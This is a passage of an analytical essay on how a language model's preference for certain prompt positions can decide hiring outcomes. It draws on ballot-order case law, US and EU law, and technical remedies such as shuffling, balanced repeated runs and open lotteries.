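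The earliest arrival does not obviously deserve priority. In *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, Filleul and Racine (2025) discuss a proposal by Haustein and Jox that a mental health centre should see its most recent referrals first. Filleul and Racine call the proposal original and provocative, but they think it has the same difficulties as other rules that experts derive from general principles. The proposal might give some support to an employer whose software lists the newest files first, but only if the employer chose that order for a reason.

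The case for first come, first served in hiring is strongest when an employer stops reading applications early, because the rule saves him work. If he announces the rule, applicants know that applying early helps, though the rule may still favour people with good contacts and free evenings. A firm whose model reads every application anyway doesn't save this work, and if it hasn't told applicants that the date matters, they have no reason to hurry.

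## What the law recognises when position decides

American courts have disagreed for decades about the order of names on a ballot. A candidate at the top can gain votes from people who mark the first name they see, much as A can win because her file came first. When candidates or voters object, some courts hold that the order causes no injury that a court can recognise. Others accept any random draw, and a few have required officials to rotate the names so that each candidate gets a turn at the top.

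### What the top of a ballot is worth

The best measurements come from California, which has drawn lots for ballot order since 1975. State law requires officials to put each letter of the alphabet in an opaque capsule of uniform weight, shake the capsules vigorously in a container and draw them one by one. The order of the letters drawn sets the order of names in the first of 80 districts. In each later district, the name at the top of the previous district's list moves to the bottom.

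Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used these draws to study 473 candidates in statewide elections between 1978 and 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share in districts that listed her first with her share in the other districts. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
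|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The effect of ballot order on the two main parties in general elections is indistinguishable from zero. Ho and Imai suggest that voters stop reading once the next name seems unlikely to be worth the effort. A party label tells voters a lot, but all the candidates in a primary have the same one. Order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries, so it seems to matter most when voters have little other information.

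Earlier research had found much larger effects, including one of 9.5 points for George W. Bush in California in 2000. Ho and Imai show that the districts that listed Bush near the top also had more registered Republicans. A single draw followed by a fixed rotation can coincide with such differences by chance, so Ho and Imai needed to study many elections. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examined over 29,000 local elections in California and again found that candidates listed first receive more votes.

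### When a draw is enough

California adopted its lottery because of a lawsuit. Santa Monica used to list incumbent council members first on the ballot, then the other candidates, with each group in alphabetical order. Two challengers sued. In *Gould v. Grubb*, a unanimous California Supreme Court held that both rules violated equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that governments treat people equally (Tobriner, 1975). Because the order affected the weight of people's votes, the city needed a compelling reason for it. Helping voters find a name quickly wasn't compelling, and the city could do that by sending out sample ballots.

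The city argued that it wasn't responsible for voters who chose carelessly. Tobriner replied that the city had decided which candidates would benefit from that carelessness. One could say the same to a firm that blames its model, at least if the firm knows that the model favours certain slots and controls the order of the files.

A brief supporting the city pointed out that someone has to come first. Tobriner answered that rotation could largely remove the effect, and that the city couldn't deliberately favour incumbents in any case. He called rotation the most equitable system but didn't require it. He accepted a lottery because it doesn't "continually work a disadvantage upon a fixed class of candidates". On this reasoning, Zoe has a complaint because her name puts her last on every alphabetical list, but B has none if her firm shuffled the files.

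Courts in Michigan (1940) and Arizona (1958) had gone further and ordered rotation. The difference matters when most voters do have a preference. Suppose that 5% of voters mark whichever name is first, and the other 95% prefer X to Y by 51 to 49. If the ballot lists Y first, the result is

X: 0.95 × 0.51 = 48.45%

Y: 0.95 × 0.49 + 0.05 = 51.55%

When Y is listed first, Y wins, though most of the voters who considered the candidates preferred X. If one draw sets the order for the whole election, this happens half the time. If officials rotate the names so that each is first on half the ballots, the careless voters give X and Y 2.5 percentage points each, and X wins by 50.95% to 49.05%. A draw gives the candidates equal chances of the top place, while rotation also protects the result. If the slot overturned a preference for B, she would want the result protected too.

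Some draws don't provide equal chances. Before 2008, New Hampshire randomised the names on its primary ballots and then rotated them between precincts. Miller (2010) describes in *Election by Lottery* how the state dropped the rotation in 2008 and drew one letter, Z, to decide where in the alphabet the list would start. This put Hillary Clinton above Barack Obama throughout the state. Miller suggests that the ballot order is an overlooked possible cause of Clinton's unexpected victory.

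Drawing only a starting letter also gives some names better odds than others. If the candidates are Adams and Baker, Baker comes first only when the letter is B, a chance of 1 in 26. California avoids this by drawing all 26 letters in random order, which gives Adams and Baker equal chances of coming first. An engineer who "randomises" an alphabetical list of applicants by picking a random starting point would introduce the same bias as New Hampshire's method.

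### When an average proves no injury

In Florida, candidates of the party that won the last election for governor appear first on the ballot. Democratic voters and organisations challenged the rule after years of Republican governors. Their expert Jon Krosnick, who had also worked on the Bush estimate, testified that being listed first had given candidates an average advantage of about five percentage points. The trial judge accepted this and struck the rule down.

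Pryor (2020), writing for a federal appeals court in *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State*, ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. To have standing to sue in federal court, people must show that they have suffered or will suffer an injury of their own, that the defendant caused it, and that a judgment would probably put it right. Pryor held that voters aren't injured just because their candidate loses. They might be injured if the ballot order diluted their votes, but an average effect couldn't show that this would happen in any particular election, because the effect could be zero in some contests and far more than five points in others.

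The California court had been much less demanding about evidence. None of the experts in *Gould v. Grubb* had studied Santa Monica's own elections, but Tobriner let the trial judge infer that the general findings applied there. Both approaches have some merit. Requiring separate proof for every town would be odd, but Ho and Imai's results suggest that order can make almost no difference in some contests even when it has an effect on average.

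Pryor also dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had sued Florida's Secretary of State, although county officials were responsible for ordering the names, and because he thought courts had no legal standard for a fair order. Arkansas uses a lottery, Kentucky rotates the names, and Minnesota starts with the major party that won the fewest votes last time. He concluded that choosing between such ideas of fairness is a political question.

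The appeals court refused to reconsider the case that October. Ballot Access News' *Eleventh Circuit Won’t Rehear Florida Democratic Party Lawsuit on Ballot Order* describes the ruling as sharply at odds with 50 years of decisions by other federal courts.

### When competing at a disadvantage is an injury

Arizona has a similar rule, applied county by county. In *Mecinas v. Hobbs*, Rakoff (2022), writing for a different federal appeals court, allowed the Democratic National Committee's challenge to proceed. He identified the injury as having to compete at a disadvantage imposed by the state, so the committee didn't need to show that ballot order had changed the winner of any election.

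He also rejected the idea that courts can't judge ballot order. They don't have to find the ideal order, because any order that isn't based on party, such as drawing lots or rotating the names, would remove the constitutional problem. The ruling came at an early stage of the case, when judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, and it didn't decide whether Arizona's rule was unlawful.

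Rakoff mentions alphabetical order as an example of a politically neutral arrangement, although Tobriner had found it unconstitutional. The two cases protect people against different things. The objection in Rakoff's Arizona case was to favouring a party, so it would not cover a candidate disadvantaged by being called Young. Tobriner found alphabetical order unconstitutional in California because the same people kept losing out, whatever their party.

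In *Kim v. Hanlon* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a temporary order against New Jersey's "county line", a ballot layout that grouped candidates endorsed by the local party in one row or column. Andy Kim, who was running for the US Senate, argued that this pushed rival candidates into worse places. The court agreed that he and his fellow challengers would probably succeed. But the case concerned the grouping of names as well as their order, and party endorsement decided who got the favoured places, so it is not a precedent for challenging an order set by a fair random draw.

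### From candidates to applicants

Voters don't have to justify their choices to candidates. Someone may vote for the first name on the list, or the funniest one, and the candidate who loses that vote has no legal complaint against the voter. The judges in these cases considered whether the state could decide who got the careless votes, and didn't blame voters for casting them.

An employer both arranges the files, as the state arranges a ballot, and makes the choice, as voters do. If a court compared the employer to the state, B might have a complaint about the arrangement, but employers' freedom to choose staff makes them more like voters. The constitutional guarantees in the ballot cases bind only governments, so a private firm wouldn't have to satisfy them even if the comparison with the state were perfect.

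B's interest also differs from the one Tobriner protected. He was mainly concerned with voters whose votes lost weight, and he left open how strictly courts should review rules that affect a candidate's own right to run. In hiring, the firm is the equivalent of those voters, because presentation order overrides the firm's preference, and the firm is free to accept that.

Rakoff's idea of injury fits B better, because she had to compete from a worse position. She might also have better evidence than the Florida voters did. If she could rerun the comparison with the two files swapped, she could measure the effect in her own contest instead of relying on an average. But proving an injury would only get her into court. She would still need a law that made the disadvantage unlawful, and under the reasoning in either *Gould v. Grubb* or *Mecinas v. Hobbs*, a random order would have been good enough.

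### Private employers in the United States

Most American workers are employed at will, which means the employer can dismiss them for any reason, even a bad one, or for no reason, unless a statute or contract forbids it. The doctrine covers only dismissal, but private employers have much the same freedom in hiring. If B proved that swapping two files reversed the result, she would show that the firm rejected her for a bad reason, which is generally lawful. The proof might help if the firm had made a binding promise about how it would choose, but job advertisements seldom amount to one.

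Discrimination law limits this freedom. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even if it didn't intend to discriminate (disparate-impact liability). The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win if the employer refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

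To make a disparate-impact claim, B would first have to show that the practice disproportionately affected a protected group, usually by comparing selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. Swapping two files shows only that position affects results, so she would also need evidence that the firm's list put her group in the worse positions. The firm would then have trouble showing that being first in a prompt is related to engineering. If B has no protected-group claim, disparate-impact law gives her no remedy, however large the order effect is.

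Local rules can also miss order effects. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but the audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a model that always picked the first file could pass if the auditor shuffled the applicants.

Even a good disparate-impact claim may be hard to prove. Bommasani and colleagues could check for adverse impact job by job at pymetrics because they had access to the company's records. A rejected applicant would normally have to sue before seeing similar records.

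Applicants can expect less federal help with disparate-impact claims than before. In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the order didn't take away applicants' right to sue under Title VII, but they became more likely to have to gather the evidence and pay for the case themselves.

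### Public employers and government agencies

If B had applied to a government department, the Constitution would bind the employer. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed a "class of one" to claim equal protection. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a homeowner complained that her village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. She could bring the claim without belonging to a disadvantaged group, as long as she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in the same position without a rational basis.

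This sounds promising for B, whose file may have been as good as A's in every respect. But in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court held that such claims don't apply to public employment. Anup Engquist, who had lost her job at a state laboratory, said the reasons were arbitrary and malicious. Chief Justice Roberts compared decisions about staff to those of a police officer on a busy road who can stop only some of the speeding drivers. The drivers he stops can't complain merely because he let others go, since such discretion always means treating similar people differently.

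The comparison may not cover a slot preference, because the Court wanted to protect subjective judgments about individuals, and nobody exercises judgment when a model picks the first of two equal files. Still, the Court excluded class-of-one claims from public employment altogether, without asking how each decision was made. Engquist was an employee, but the reasoning seems to apply to applicants as well. B would therefore probably lose a class-of-one claim even if she proved the preference by swapping the files. She would also struggle to show that anyone had treated her differently on purpose.

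Federal civil service law comes closer to what B wants. Under one of its merit principles, agencies should select people solely on their relative ability, knowledge and skills, after fair and open competition. A slot preference that overturns a ranking is hard to reconcile with this, but the principle doesn't by itself let a rejected applicant sue. She would have to find a more specific rule that the agency had broken and use the complaint procedures for federal staff, where a swap test could be useful evidence.

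Outside employment, American law sometimes treats arbitrariness itself as grounds for complaint. The Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in *State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant information and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

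Suppose an agency used a language model to choose between two grant applications, and the losing applicant showed that the model chose whichever came first. The agency could hardly claim a rational connection between the applications and the result, unless it had found them equal and decided to draw lots. The swap test would be strong evidence if the applicant could get it before the court. If she won, the court would usually order a new decision rather than award her the grant. Rejected applicants for federal jobs can seldom bring this kind of challenge, because the civil service statutes send most federal staffing disputes elsewhere.

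Creel and Hellman's view that a private employer wrongs nobody by choosing badly therefore fits American employment law quite well. The law requires more of an agency using powers that Congress gave it for a purpose.

### Fairness and automated decisions in Europe

European data protection law applies to private employers and protects people whether or not they belong to a protected group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Under its preamble, organisations that profile people should also use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and reduce the risk of errors.

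B could argue that a procedure isn't appropriate if swapping two files reverses its answer. Her test would be relevant evidence, especially if the firm knew about the problem. But the GDPR doesn't define fairness, and its preamble guides how courts read the rules without creating duties. It isn't clear that a court would find one order effect unfair when the firm had shuffled the files. To get compensation, B would also have to prove that the breach caused her some damage. That is easier if her file's position overturned a clear preference for her than if it broke a tie.

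Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Where such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. A swap test would give B something concrete to cite when contesting her rejection, though it wouldn't entitle her to the job.

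Article 22 may not apply if a recruiter really considers the candidates before deciding, but it is more likely to apply if the recruiter approves whatever the software recommends. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A vendor's ranking of applicants might also count as one, which would give B a claim against the vendor as well as the employer.

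A person challenging such a decision would first need to find out what happened. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the credit agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

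The ruling gives B a good argument that the firm should tell her where her file came in the order, at least if Article 22 covers the decision. When the order in which files are given to a model determines the outcome, that order is part of the procedure actually applied.

But the Court also said that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm could truthfully explain that B would have won with another year's experience and say nothing about the order. B could reply that her place in the prompt is information about her, and so personal data. The ruling doesn't settle that point. It arose from credit scoring, where each customer is normally assessed alone.

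A successful swap test would help B show that such an explanation was incomplete. But she is unlikely to have one when she makes her request, because she doesn't have A's file. The firm couldn't simply give it to her, since A also has data protection rights.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bears more directly on the technical fault. It classes systems intended for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently on both. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

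A system that reverses its choice when someone swaps the order of the files looks inconsistent in the ordinary sense. Whether it breaches Article 15 would depend on how often this happens and what level of robustness is appropriate. One reversal between two nearly equal applicants probably wouldn't be enough. A series of tests showing that the system regularly picks the first applicant over better ones would be much stronger evidence. A provider that had never tested for this would have difficulty explaining why.

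These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Regulators enforce these duties. B could take her evidence to the national authority, but the Act doesn't give her a right to compensation from the provider if it broke Article 15.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person had a real part. The explanation has to describe the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. If presentation order decided the result, it seems reasonable to call it a main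 element, but a firm that ran the comparison only once wouldn't know that order had mattered.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so B may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either. Until then, a European applicant who suspects that her slot decided the outcome must rely mainly on the GDPR.

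## Which remedies answer which complaint

A firm can change how its software handles slots regardless of what the law requires, and most of the changes are cheap. But B has several complaints, and a change that answers one may not answer the others.

### A fresh shuffle for every decision

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the files randomly each time the software compares them. This takes a line or two of code and no extra prompts. As long as the program doesn't reset its random seed before each comparison, names and application dates no longer affect anyone's slot. The Greens no longer come second more often than the Blues, and B's slot at one employer is unrelated to her slot at the next.

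Shuffling doesn't weaken the model's preference for a slot, and Yin and colleagues object that it merely randomises who benefits. Even if the system ranks B slightly higher, she still loses when she lands in the wrong slot, and a letter telling her that she lacked experience is still misleading. The firm should at least record the order it used. Without that record, nobody could later check whether slots had affected its decisions.

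### Sharing the good positions

Shuffling works better when many people choose from the same list. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, sends more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly email listing new economics papers. It used to send everyone the same list, with the papers in the order they became ready. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to be First* that the paper at the top was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years.

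The order of the papers was already effectively random, so no economist could complain about her chances before the draw. But a single draw set the order for every reader. In the published version, Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy people skim the list and concentrate on the first few papers.

In September 2015 the NBER's president, James Poterba, announced that each message would list the papers in its own random order. In his letter, reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *NBER randomizes*, he said the aim was to avoid inequities between papers. If a week's list has 20 papers, each paper now comes first in about 1,150 of the 23,000 messages, give or take a few dozen. Readers may skim as much as before, but this now helps every paper about equally. Authors get nearly the same mix of positions, as well as equal chances of a good one.

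Sharing positions equally ignores merit, which a recruitment website might want to reward. In 2018 Asia Biega, Krishna Gummadi and Gerhard Weikum proposed dividing attention over a series of rankings, so that each person's total is in proportion to her merit. Suppose A and B appear in 100 recruiters' searches, and whoever comes first gets 90% of the attention. If A's merit is 5 and B's is 5.1, B should get 50.5% of the total. She does if the website puts her first in a share x of the searches, where

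0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.505

so x is about 0.51. A website that always put B first because of her small lead would give her 90%.

Singh, Kempe and Joachims extended the idea in 2021 to cases where merit is uncertain. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) describes this proposal as allocating goods by the probability that each person is among the best candidates. If the evidence gives B a 60% chance of being the better engineer, she should come first in about 60% of searches.

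These methods suit a website with many searches. A firm with one vacancy makes one choice and can't split the job between candidates. It can, however, run its model many times and give each run its own list, as if each run were a separate reader.

### Running the comparison in several orders

With two applicants, the firm can run the comparison in both orders and accept the result only if the same person wins twice. Longer lists have far too many orders to try them all:

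| Applicants | All possible orders | Orders needed to put everyone in each slot once | Prompts needed to compare every pair both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 | 90 |

Moving the top file to the bottom after each run, as California does with its ballots, puts each applicant in every position once. But applicants keep the same neighbors in nearly every order, which matters if a résumé looks worse after an excellent one. Comparing applicants in pairs avoids long lists, but it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

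Requiring the same verdict in both orders can produce many ties. If the favoured slot wins 90% of comparisons at temperature 0, the verdict must flip for at least 80% of pairs when the firm swaps the files. In the other 20%, the favoured slot wins in one of the two orders, which accounts for the remaining 10% of its wins. By this reasoning, at least three-quarters of the closely matched pairs that Yin and colleagues tested would end as ties. An ordinary pile of applications would produce fewer.

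If the firm settles those ties by tossing a coin, B's chance is exactly what it was with a single shuffled prompt. Let p be her chance of winning when she is first and q her chance when she is second. She gets the job if she wins both runs, and half the time if she wins only one:

pq + ½[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = ½(p + q)

A single prompt in random order also gives her ½(p + q), so the second run doesn't protect her from losing to a slightly weaker applicant.

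It does show the firm that the order mattered, so the firm can interview both applicants, look for more evidence, or tell B truthfully that the comparison was too close to call. The firm also has to decide how to break the tie. If it picks whichever file comes first in its database, it restores the link to names and dates that shuffling removed.

### Asking many times

The firm can find out whether B has a slight lead by using Yin and colleagues' test, which repeats the comparison at a higher temperature with each order used equally often. The test also measures how strong the preference is, since a résumé that wins 80% of the runs has a clearer lead than one that wins 60%.

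The number of runs depends on how small a lead the firm wants to detect. If B would win 57% of runs in the long term, as résumés did in some of Yin and colleagues' tests, she needs roughly 135 runs to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead. If she would win 51%, she needs about 6,800. If the lead is small enough, the firm should call it a tie, because its software is unlikely to measure engineering ability that finely. Fixing the number of runs in advance also prevents a recruiter from stopping when her friend happens to be winning.

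Running the model more times can't reveal a preference if presentation order determines every result. If the model favours one person because of her name, averaging over orders will reproduce that bias more reliably.

For long lists, Lin and colleagues tried dividing the options into small groups, choosing a winner from each and then comparing the winners. With 160 options this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, similar to the gain from combining several shuffled orders, although it also took more computation than a single prompt. None of the tasks involved hiring, where assigning applicants to groups at random would add another element of luck. If a firm splits 160 applicants at random into 16 groups of ten and keeps one from each, the second-best applicant has a 9 in 159 chance, or about 6%, of being in the same group as the best and so being eliminated. That does no harm if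 the firm wants only the best person, but it would keep a strong candidate off a shortlist.

### Scoring each file separately

A firm can avoid slots by giving each file its own prompt. In Roy and colleagues' first experiment, which included 14 job descriptions, scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications more often than ratings from 1 to 5 or a choice between "shortlist" and "reject". For a backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave a résumé that met the basic requirements an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When they asked only whether to shortlist the applicant, the model shortlisted all three versions every time.

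The scores were hard to turn into decisions because the best cutoff varied between models, and even the best one didn't always match a model's own shortlisting decisions well. Roy and colleagues measured the match by balanced accuracy, which averages how often the cutoff agrees with the model about the applicants it shortlists and about those it rejects. It was about 99% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers advise employers to calibrate the software for each job, perhaps with a small pilot study.

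Separate scores can be arbitrary in other ways. Roy and colleagues found no overall difference between caste groups, but some individual scores differed sharply. When an IT résumé was missing two qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. It scored the complete résumé 85 under both names. An applicant who lost 23 points because of her surname would have at least as good a complaint as B.

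The firm could ask for evidence of each qualification instead of an overall score. All four models reliably detected when the researchers added a preferred qualification, but they detected a missing required one between 26% and 87% of the time, depending on the model.

If applicants' scores tie, the firm still has to choose between them. Separate scoring also doesn't help an applicant whom every employer's software underrates. Like Juan, whom one model always missed, she gets the same low score wherever she applies.

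### Making the model less sensitive to position

Du and Liu try to repair the model itself so that it can compare a whole list in one prompt. Their system, L3TR, changes which parts of the prompt the model can connect and how it represents word positions. They trained it on lists of only four résumés, with randomly sampled labels so that it could handle longer lists later.

One test of L3TR used lists of 15 résumés and moved the one a recruiter had approved through all 15 slots. L3TR's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by only 0.014 between the best slot and the worst. The difference was 0.208 for a version trained on the same kind of lists without L3TR's special design. In the main test, L3TR put the approved résumé first in 81% of lists, compared with 70% for a trained model that judged each résumé separately.

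The other 14 résumés in each list were random, so most were probably poor matches for the job. The test therefore doesn't show how well the system separates finalists with similar qualifications, where slots matter most. The method also requires a model that the firm can modify and a large set of recruiters' past decisions (Du and Liu had about 30,000 approved matches). A model that learns from such decisions may also learn the recruiters' prejudices.

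They add a correction that needs no further training. Suppose that, over a sample of past jobs, the model gives the first slot an average probability of 60% and the second slot 40%. In B's contest, it gives A, who is first, 55% and B 45%. Dividing each figure by the average for its slot gives

A: 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92

B: 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13

and B wins. A did worse than applicants in the first slot usually do, and B did better than those in the second.

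The correction takes only one prompt per decision, but the firm needs access to the model's probabilities as well as its answer. The correction also works only if the slot preference stays the same from one comparison to the next, and Yin and colleagues found that it can reverse between strong and weak résumés. A correction estimated from strong applicants and applied to weak ones could double the bias instead of removing it.

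### Drawing lots openly

Some applicants will remain tied after all this, and the firm can choose between them by a lottery that it tells applicants about in advance. It should decide how small a difference counts as a tie before it knows whom the rule will help. An ordinary random-number program should pick the winner, since a language model asked to choose at random may favour some applicants over others. If the firm also keeps a record that an outsider can check, B doesn't have to rely on the firm's claim that it held only one draw.

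Jain and colleagues go further and argue for including some applicants who aren't exactly tied. They draw on Broome's view that a slightly weaker claim should still count for something. They add that predictions are uncertain, so an employer who always takes the highest scores treats small differences as more reliable than they are. When many employers do this, the same people can be rejected every time.

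One proposed remedy is a partial lottery. Suppose 40 people apply for ten interviews. The firm gives five interviews to the five highest scorers, then draws the other five winners one at a time from the next ten people, removing each winner before drawing again. Each person's chance in a draw is her score divided by the total score of everyone still in it. If the ten scores are 70, 71, and so on up to 79, they add up to 745, so the chances in the first draw run from 9.4% to 10.6%.

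In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, several employers each selected a quarter of the applicants. A partial lottery lowered the expected quality of those selected by about 2%. With more than two employers, it also lowered the share of applicants rejected everywhere by more than 20%. The researchers also used Swiss data on unemployed people, where the aim was to identify those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predictions was right only 63% of the time, and randomising half the places near the cutoff reduced that success rate by 0.8%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the apparent loss may sometimes not be real, because it falls within the uncertainty of the predictions.

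The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win it in a lottery, even a weighted one. Jain and colleagues leave very strong and very weak claims out of the draw for this reason. Other critics say that nobody can calculate the strength of a claim precisely enough to set the odds. Jain and colleagues reply that every way of allocating scarce goods has this problem. The reply is fair, though it favours an equal draw among people with similar claims over a formula with exact weights.

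Their argument also assumes that applicants have claims to the job, which many people would deny. An employer who denies it could still use a lottery to keep favouritism out of close decisions. A lottery near the cutoff can't help someone whose score is far too low for a bad reason. Jain and Creel (2025) later warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that all the equally good models may classify some qualified people as risky, so choosing among those models doesn't help those people either.

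Shuffling the applicants once before prompting the model gives each applicant a chance of winning equal to the share of possible orders in which she wins. That chance includes any effect of the model's preference for certain positions. An open lottery that uses the same shares as its odds would leave every applicant's chances unchanged. A lottery improves on a single shuffle only if the firm can defend the odds it announces.

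Jain and colleagues point out that some public schools and medical schools have used lotteries to admit students, and that hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. In those cases the institution decided to hold a lottery. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a separate judgment and isn't competing with anyone else.

### Giving the decision to a person

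A firm might leave the slots unchanged and rely on a recruiter to catch bad results. The best evidence that this could work comes from the college admissions study *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* The researchers trained two similarly accurate models to predict which applicants a selective American university would admit. Each application in the 2022 cycle came with a 1-to-10 score from one of the models, chosen at random. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants.

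Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). The admissions officers seem to have offset most of the arbitrary difference between the models. The researchers say their data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would still raise a person's chance by about a quarter.

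The officers also had more information than many recruiters do, because they read each applicant's essays and recommendation letters. The university told them to treat the score as a rough guide, and no score automatically rejected anyone. The experiment varied which score an officer saw, not the applicant's position in the presentation order. The researchers can't tell whether the officers corrected for unreliable scores or paid them little attention. Roy and colleagues cite a résumé-screening experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model did change reviewers' decisions.

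A recruiter who sees only "Recommended: A" probably won't reconsider B. B has a better chance if the recruiter gets both files and a note that the model changed its answer when the order changed. Yin and colleagues suggest using a strong order effect as a signal for further review, which would save the recruiter's time for close cases. The firm should vary the order in which recruiters read the files, since order affects people's judgments too.

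### Comparing the remedies

A firm can combine several of these remedies. It could compare finalists in several orders, allow ties, ask a recruiter to read the tied files, and draw lots if the recruiter can't choose between them either.

The table considers each remedy alone, and only the part of each complaint that slots cause. "Depends" means that the remedy answers the complaint if the firm breaks the remaining ties with a fresh, open draw, but the complaint returns if the firm goes back to the order of the database. The lottery row applies only to applicants who are really tied, and the last row assumes that the recruiter reads both files before seeing a recommendation.

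| Remedy | No reason | No consideration | False reason | Unfair lottery | Systemic rejection | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh shuffle | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Both orders, one run each | Partly | Partly | Partly | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Many runs in balanced orders | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Separate scores | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Depends | Depends | Depends |
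| Position-robust model | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Declared lottery | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
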